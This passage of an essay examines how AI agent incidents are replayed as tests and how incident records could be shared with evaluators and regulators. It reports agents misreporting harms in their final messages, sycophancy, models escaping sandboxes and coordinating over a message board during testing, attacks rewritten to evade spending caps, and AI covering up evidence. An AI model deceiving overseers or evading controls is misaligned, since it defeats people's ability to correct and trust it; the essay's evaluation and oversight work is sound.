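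The developers' column is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The comparison counted duplicate mentions, and 96% of the risk sections were exact copies of others, so the percentages partly reflect which cards people copied. A language model also did most of the sorting. When the team checked it against risks that people had already labelled, it agreed on 83%, and most of the disagreements involved malicious use, misinformation and technical failures. (The team argues that many of these weren't really mistakes, because the categories overlap.)

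Model cards don't reliably show what developers tested, because a developer may leave out a risk it tested for, such as fraud, or list one it didn't test for, such as bias. Many of the listed risks are also too vague to test. One card for a text-to-video model lists "outputs realistic faces" as a risk but doesn't describe a harm that could result, such as a scam. From an incident report, a test designer can at least learn what somebody did with the model and who was hurt.

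### Turning an incident into a test

Suppose the property company wants a test based on the morning when its agent charged a tenant four times. It could proceed as follows:

1. Rebuild the conditions from the log, including the request, the system prompt, the ledger page and the payment tool that timed out.
2. Replace the tenant's personal data.
3. Write variants with different amounts, error messages and tasks.
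4. Run the old configuration and check that it fails.
5. Run the corrected configuration and check that it passes.

An agent's own account is a poor substitute for the log. Wang and colleagues checked the final messages from 136 experimental runs in which Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm, and 77 of the messages left out the harm or denied it. Public reports also leave things out. Eleven of the incidents that current models did not repeat at first needed a product detail missing from the report, such as whether the chat window displayed images.

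The rebuilt run doesn't have to match the original word for word. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared two ways of rebuilding failed runs. One looked much better when the text had to match exactly, but most of the difference disappeared when the runs were compared by final database state and the task checker's verdict. For the rent agent, the number of charges matters more than the wording of its messages.

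Removing personal data can accidentally remove the fault. If the company gives each charge a new random account number, the four charges no longer look like duplicates, so it should replace each value with the same substitute wherever it appears. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software that removes sensitive values before storing a recording but keeps the structure the test needs. Stricter privacy rules can prevent reconstruction altogether. After faults degraded Claude in August and September 2025, Anthropic said that its privacy controls had kept engineers from examining the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs.

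### Replaying the tool or the model

The company must also decide which parts of the incident to run again. If the test plays back the whole recording, the tenant still gets charged four times, no matter what the company has fixed. Chronicle therefore plays back some steps and runs the others live with new code.

In one of its six examples, an agent mistakes a dollar amount for a number of shares and sells about $190,000 of stock when the user asked for about $1,000. The test replays the model's mistaken order to the repaired trading tool, which should refuse it. All six tests failed with the faulty tool and passed with the repaired one. However, Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together and used simulated models, so the results show only that the mechanism works.

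A test like this checks the tool but not the model, because the model's order comes from the recording. To test the model, the company has to rerun it from the time-out, and the result will vary from run to run. The rent agent repeated a charge after about 7% of time-outs, so a single run of the faulty version would pass about 93% of the time. The company would need 42 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Confirming the repair takes more runs. If the new version gets through 300 without a failure, its true failure rate is probably below 1%.

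Wang and colleagues created 108 replications of 96 incidents and had models make the decisions again. They paired nearly every replication with a control, a copy that lacks only the suspected cause. For the Replit deletion, they built a project whose automated software tests used the same database as the live website, so that running the tests wiped the live data. Current models wiped the live data in about half of the runs. In the control, the tests used a temporary database, and none of the 15 runs lost live data. This is good evidence that the shared database mattered, at least in the rebuilt version.

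Across all replications, five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek caused the reported harm in 18–33% of runs, compared with at most 1% of control runs. All five caused harm more often in replications without an attacker than in those with instructions from untrusted text. These results are stronger evidence for testing for failures without an attacker than any count of incidents could be, although the rates come from situations built to contain a hazard, not from ordinary use.

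The paper reports reproducing the harm in 89% of its 108 replications, but only 57 (53%) reproduced it in the main runs with current models. Another 23 worked only with older or weaker models, and 16 worked after further rounds of changes, such as giving the agent more turns. Where all 15 runs of a replication were harmless, the true rate of harm could still be about 20%.

### Checking that the repair works

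An agent may behave better after a change for reasons unrelated to the repair. To control for this, Wang and colleagues followed each tool's output with either a warning that named the hazard and its consequence or a placebo, which was a neutral note of the same length. They used replications in which the models had usually caused harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 runs with the warning, while the five models' harm rates stayed between 83% and 98% with the neutral note.

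The company should also check that the repaired agent still does its job, because a fix could prevent double charges by stopping the agent from collecting rent at all. When a simulated user had to approve risky actions, none of the five models caused harm, but GPT-5.6-luna finished only 7 of 27 tasks (26%), compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without a defence.

A repair can pass the original case and fail a slightly different one. Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to their repaired tools, and the tests caught 51. No test based on those recordings could have caught 110 of the others. For instance, if someone mistakenly raised a trading tool's limit from $10,000 to $100,000, the tool would still refuse the recorded $190,000 order, so the test would miss the mistake.

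Attackers can exploit the same weakness. Wang and colleagues found in their replications that Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 5 of 144 runs with checks such as spending caps and lists of permitted actions in place. When they rewrote the attacks to get around the checks, the model caused harm in 22 of 69 runs.

### Training to the test

Training a model on the incident is riskier than repairing a tool, because the test may then no longer be a reliable measure of the model's behaviour. Anthropic trained a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas resembling those in one of its evaluations. The model misbehaved less on that evaluation, but it did no better on separate audits that the training hadn't imitated. Anthropic considers such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without greatly reducing it. Other training, including on documents about the principles Claude should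 follow and stories about AIs behaving admirably, improved behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

The property company's supplier could guard against this by dividing its variants before anyone starts fixing the agent. It might train the agent on payment time-outs and hold back cases where a time-out occurs while the agent is booking a repair or emailing a tenant. If the agent stops repeating payments but still books two plumbers after a time-out, it has not learned to handle time-outs in general.

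Published incidents are harder to keep out of training data. Wang and colleagues showed three models the opening of each replication and asked which incident it came from. The models answered correctly in only 12 of the 108 cases, and they caused harm in those 12 about as often as in the rest. That is mildly reassuring, but a model could learn the right response from news coverage without being able to name the incident.

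Running the whole set of tests on a new model costs only $0.54 to $47. Wang and colleagues ran them on Claude Sonnet 5.5, which caused harm in 12% of runs, compared with 15–35% for the five earlier models on the same cases. But only 63 of the 108 replications were usable, because a safety filter returned empty replies in 30 and a setup error ruled out 15. Sonnet 5.5 had also built most of the tests, so another model's result would be easier to interpret.

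### Why a tested system failed anyway

If a system fails despite testing, an investigator can consider four explanations, each of which leaves different evidence.

| Explanation | Records to check | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tested the behaviour | The list of test cases at release | No case covers it |
| The test conditions were different | The test's configuration and the incident's log | The tested version fails when rerun in the incident's conditions |
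| Somebody saw the warning and accepted it | Dated test results and release decisions | The people who approved the release knew the result |
| The system changed afterwards | The dated change log and a copy of the old version | In the incident's conditions, the old version passes and the new one fails |

The test may also have been too small or badly graded, which the number of cases and their transcripts would reveal.

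Several explanations can apply to the same incident. In the rent case, the developer accepted a warning, which looked minor only because the test conditions were unrealistic.

Testing the right model under the wrong conditions could badly mislead a developer. In the replications by Wang and colleagues, differences between incidents accounted for 75% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between the five models for only 2%. The 2% applies only to those five fairly similar models, though, and older models repeated several mistakes that the five avoided.

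### Investigations that separate the explanations

The clearest published example is Anthropic's investigation of the complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026. Anthropic found three faults, all caused by changes to a product already in use. The tests had missed or allowed them for different reasons.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning after its tests showed that less reasoning made answers slightly worse but waits much shorter. It reversed the decision on 7 April after users objected.

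The second change, on 26 March, introduced the bug that made Claude forgetful in sessions that had been idle. Code reviews and automated tests missed it. An unrelated change to how the product displayed reasoning hid the bug in most sessions, so staff didn't notice it even when they tried the public version. The main problem here was that test conditions differed from those in which users encountered the bug.

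On 16 April, after weeks of testing had found no problem, Anthropic told the model to keep its messages short. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. The earlier testing had not included that test, though Anthropic could have run it before the change.

Anthropic could separate these causes because it knew when it had made each change and could rerun the product with and without it. It had found this harder in 2025. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day Anthropic made a routine change to how it distributed requests between servers, but it didn't immediately connect the two.

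After an update in April 2025, GPT-4o began flattering users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says none of the tests used for release decisions measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. Most test results looked good, and users in a small trial liked the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. I would class this mainly as a missing test, because the testers hadn't identified flattery as the problem. OpenAI said it would add a sycophancy test to its release process and give more weight to testers' impressions.

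The warnings before the break-in at Hugging Face were more specific, although that incident happened during testing rather than after a release. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI knew in late May 2026 that models were exploiting a flaw to reach the open internet. On 27 June, a monitor raised another alert, about agents using an improvised message board to move around the network. The staff on duty decided the evaluation could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) attributes the account to a technical report that OpenAI released in August. To judge how bad the decision was at the time, an outsider would also need to know how many similar alerts staff had correctly dismissed.

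Investigators can't always find the cause. Anthropic recreated its models' cybersecurity incidents in simulated environments and searched its training for the source of the biased reasoning that Claude Mythos 5 had shown in one incident. It found no single root cause, but did find that such reasoning had become less common in successive models.

In all these cases, the company that ran the tests also investigated why they failed and chose what to publish. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. The Decoder reports that METR would prefer independent researchers to carry out those investigations, or at least review them.

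## Who should hold the linked records, and who may see them?

A company that investigates its own failures can leave out whatever embarrasses it. An outside investigator could do better only with the right records, and no single organisation has them all. In the invented rent case, the developer, the property company, the payment service and the tenant each hold some of the records.

Each party has a reason to keep its part of the linked records private. The developer doesn't want to hand evidence to the tenant's lawyer. The property company has promised to protect its tenants' data. The payment service doesn't want thieves to learn how to trigger duplicate charges, and the tenant may not want a bank statement in a database. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gives two reasons for keeping information private: some safety information could help malicious actors, and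 some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | What it can link | Whom outsiders must trust |
|---|---|---|
| The developer links its own records and publishes totals | Its tests, its logs and the complaints it receives | The developer, both to match records correctly and to publish bad results |
| Evaluators work inside the company | The same records, as far as the company grants access | The evaluators, and the company not to hide anything important from them |
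| A government body receives the records | Tests, logs and reports from many companies, if the law requires them | The government, including future ones |
| An investigator demands records after a serious event | Everything that survives about one event, from every party | The investigator, and whoever decides which events qualify |

Developers can start on the first arrangement without anyone's permission, and no conversation has to leave the company. OpenAI's comparison of its forecasts with real ChatGPT traffic was an example. But if a developer announces that its tests gave warning of 40 incidents out of 100, nobody outside the company can check the 40 or find out whether there were really 150.

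### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can't veto their conclusions. It can require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

OpenAI followed in November with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive.

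The table compares three of the agreements. The terms for METR come from its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The other terms come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo's statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

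| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts |
| What the company may redact | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
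| What the evaluator may reveal about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affect the conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |
| Other limits on publication | None stated | Staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |

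Transluce's last restriction could keep the cases that matter here from the public. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face was a research model it had never released. If Transluce found that an earlier test of such a model had shown warning signs of similar behaviour, it could not publish that finding. It could still tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the unredacted findings.

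OpenAI also approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant further access. But Transluce takes no payment for the pilot and can appeal to the board committee if OpenAI refuses a request.

OpenAI's pilots focus on training and internal use. Apollo will look at whether tests can make models undermine their developers' controls and whether models do so in internal use, so it could compare the two sets of findings. None of the pilots is designed to trace a customer's complaint back to a test.

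METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. When a House of Commons committee asked for the full report, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day that commercial sensitivity might justify withholding the material from the public but not from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

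Incident records might need fewer redactions than METR's November report, which was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Competitors would want to know that, but learning that one of Anthropic's tests had missed a failure wouldn't help them much in training a better model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered misalignment risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

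Embedded evaluators have also disagreed with their hosts in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. For an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and assessed the redactions and Anthropic's reasons for them.

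This is still a matter of trusting METR. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but gives personal views in the essay, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on judgements they can't inspect. The same applies to linked records. An evaluator can tell the public that a test gave good warning, but other researchers can't improve the test or the matching method without seeing some of the cases.

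### A government body

A regulator could notice a pattern that no single company can see, such as the same agent double-charging the customers of three unrelated firms. The bodies that already receive incident reports by law get little of the information they would need to do this, because the report forms have no field for earlier tests.

As a precedent from outside AI, Stein and Dunlop cite credit card companies, which regularly send anonymised payment records to the UK's statistics office. The office publishes them for economic research. Stein and Dunlop want governments to make monitoring and reporting compulsory, and to require AI companies to give outside assessors and vetted researchers access. Regulators would also have to hire people who can interpret the data.

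A company can decline to cooperate if nothing compels it to. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic did not submit its latest model to the UK's AI safety institute for testing. In the United States, six companies that signed a White House accord agreed in December to an end-of-month deadline for hiring external safety auditors, according to *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026). The accord is nonbinding, and hiring an auditor doesn't in itself give the government any records.

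### An investigator with the power to demand records

After a plane crash, a transport safety board can examine the wreckage and demand records from the airline, the manufacturer and others. It looks for the cause and leaves punishment to other bodies. Stein and Dunlop say that investigations by these boards, together with accident monitoring, have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. A new AI board might therefore achieve little where regulators can't enforce its recommendations.

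GovAI recommends independent investigation of sufficiently serious AI incidents and near misses, which the EU's rules don't require. The law would first need to specify which data to preserve and make agents easier to trace, as GovAI also recommends. Otherwise, investigators could find that the developer has deleted the logs they need, or be unable to identify the developer at all.

The closest thing to a trial run came after the Hugging Face break-in, when two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focused mostly on 7 to 13 July. METR said OpenAI had made no redactions important to its conclusions other than those noted in the report. OpenAI took part voluntarily.

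METR's own proposal would require much more. The Decoder reports that investigators would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts or reconstruct the environments, and interview staff. This could take weeks or months, so METR suggests narrower first inquiries that could establish the basic facts sooner.

The demand for records should also cover tests of unfinished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

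An investigator with these powers could settle most questions about the rent agent, including whether the scaffolding or the model had repeated the charge. But no safety board would open a case over €2,700. A board would also need totals from the companies to calculate a failure rate.

### Sharing part of a record

Many of the reasons for keeping records secret concern people's data, and companies can reduce those concerns by sharing less of it. They can usually still match an incident to a test, because most linking keys describe the system rather than its user.

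The simplest method is to remove names, account numbers and other identifiers, but the remaining details can still identify someone. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million search queries with numbers in place of users' names, and *New York Times* reporters soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. Likewise, anyone who had read the newspaper story about the tenant could recognise a log with four €900 charges on the same morning.

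Exact and category matches are both still possible after this treatment if the log keeps the model version, the tools and the type of failure. Finding the right log is harder, because the tenant has only a payment reference and the company has removed it from the log. The company can solve this by keeping a private list that links payment references to run numbers. It then looks up the tenant's run and gives the investigator only the run number.

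Grouped summaries reveal less about individuals. A language model summarises each conversation without personal details, software groups similar summaries, and analysts see only groups above a minimum size. Anthropic's Clio system, introduced in 2024, works roughly like this. If the minimum were 100 people, the agent's 140 repeated charges would appear as a group only if they affected at least 100 tenants. A researcher could then match that group to a category of tests. If the company grouped summaries separately for each configuration, the researcher could also compare each group with tests of the same configuration. However, the researcher couldn't see the tenant's own case separately, and a failure that affected only 12 people wouldn't appear.

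A third method keeps the data on the company's server. The researcher sends a query and receives only the answer. Stein and Dunlop mention software that lets researchers work this way. The answers can still leak information. For example, someone could ask how many tenants the agent double-charged, ask again leaving out the tenant in flat 12, and subtract to find out whether that tenant was double-charged.

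To prevent this, the server can add random noise to each answer, a technique called differential privacy. Suppose the noise changes the count by less than 30 in 95% of answers. The researcher who asks about the 140 repeated charges would usually get a number between 110 and 170, or 5.5% to 8.5% of the 2,000 time-outs. That is precise enough to compare with the 7.5% in the developer's test, and the query can specify exactly the configuration that was tested. The noisy answers are useless for investigating one tenant's complaint, because the noise is meant to hide individuals.

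Queries can also connect two companies' records. The property company and the payment service could each send fingerprints of their run identifiers to a neutral party, which would count how many appear in both sets. This is fairly safe if the identifiers are long and random. Fingerprints of phone numbers would be much less safe, because anyone can calculate the fingerprint of every possible phone number and look for a match.

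Finally, a company can give different people different levels of access. The public might see totals, vetted researchers might run queries, and an investigator might read the full log of one run. Someone can then still make every kind of match. Byrne's request for a confidential copy and the unredacted report that Transluce will give OpenAI's board committee are examples of this. The disadvantage is that someone has to decide who gets which level of access, and at present that is usually the company.

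### Models that run without their developer

All of this assumes that somebody has a log. If the property company ran its agent on its own server, using an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), the model's developer would know nothing about the four charges.

Matias and Zhang therefore argue that reporting should cover the whole deployment supply chain. For the rent agent, that could mean the model's developer, the company that made the agent software, the property company and the payment service. They write that by early 2026, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and half of the downloaded agents were designed to operate in unconstrained environments.

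Matias and Zhang's memo responds to New York's RAISE Act, which identifies frontier models by the money and computing power needed to train them. They would rather judge risk by an agent's autonomy, its tools and the setting in which it works. A small downloaded model with access to a bank account can do more financial damage than a huge one that only answers questions.

In one respect, open weights make it easier to match an incident to a test. The downloaded file has a fingerprint that identifies the exact version, and the developer can't silently update or withdraw a copy that someone else already has. Years later, anybody with the file and the incident details could rerun the old test or write a new one. If the user has trained the model further or compressed it, the fingerprint changes, and an exact match requires testing the modified version.

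Measuring exposure is the bigger problem. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one copy might handle a million payments and another none. The payment service could help, since it can detect time-outs and repeated charges whatever model the customer uses. But it can't calculate how often these happen with each model unless agents identify the model they are running. Honest operators might agree to this if the agent software did it automatically. Matias and Zhang similarly recommend infrastructure that makes reporting easier.

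None of this would help with a criminal's agent, such as a self-spreading worm like the one researchers demonstrated in 2026. Its operator would keep no log for investigators and would lie about the model. Investigators would depend on the victims' network records and any copies of the agent they could recover. They couldn't safely trust a recovered agent's account of what it had done. Matias and Zhang warn that models trained by reinforcement learning have an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that no reliable way to minimise the problem exists yet. METR recommends treating the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems may start to cover up evidence.

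### The case against a central store

It might seem simplest to copy everything into one database and let a trusted body run it. There are three serious objections.

One risk is theft. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys in March and used up a substantial amount of its credit for running public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an address METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive and treated both events as near misses. A database of ways to make dozens of companies' agents fail would be a much more attractive target.

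If ten companies each have a 2% chance of having their records stolen in a given year, the expected number of companies affected is 0.2. Copying all their records to a central store with the same 2% risk would add another 0.2, because the companies would still keep their own copies and a single theft from the store would expose all ten.

A central index would be much less dangerous than a central store of the logs. For each incident, it could hold the configuration's fingerprint, the type of failure, the matching tests and the name of whoever has the log. The conversations would stay where they are until an investigator needed them. The index could still help an attacker, for example by showing that a certain agent repeats payments, so the index's operator should withhold such entries until the companies have had time to repair the fault.

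The second objection is surveillance. Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of people's conversations with AI limits political freedom, especially as politics becomes more authoritarian. They mention the option of monitoring only businesses that use autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. This would cover the rent agent and leave private chats alone, but it would miss most cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm. For those cases, regulators could require totals or grouped summaries and ask for a full conversation only with a court order or the consent of the user or the user's family.

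The last objection is that whoever runs the store could face political pressure. In November 2026, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), officials at a supposedly independent AI centre in the US Commerce Department had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A government could delay bad news about a company it favoured, or leak the records of one it was quarrelling with.

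Private holders face pressure too. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its assessors, for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, but an evaluator that hoped for such an offer might be lenient with the company it assesses. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. Matias and Zhang want strong standards for such conflicts in incident reporting generally.

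A law could reduce the holder's discretion by specifying which totals it must publish and when. Two bodies that answer to different authorities, such as a regulator and a university, could each keep a copy of the index, so that neither could remove an entry unnoticed. A second copy wouldn't prevent leaks, which is another reason to keep the conversations out of the index.
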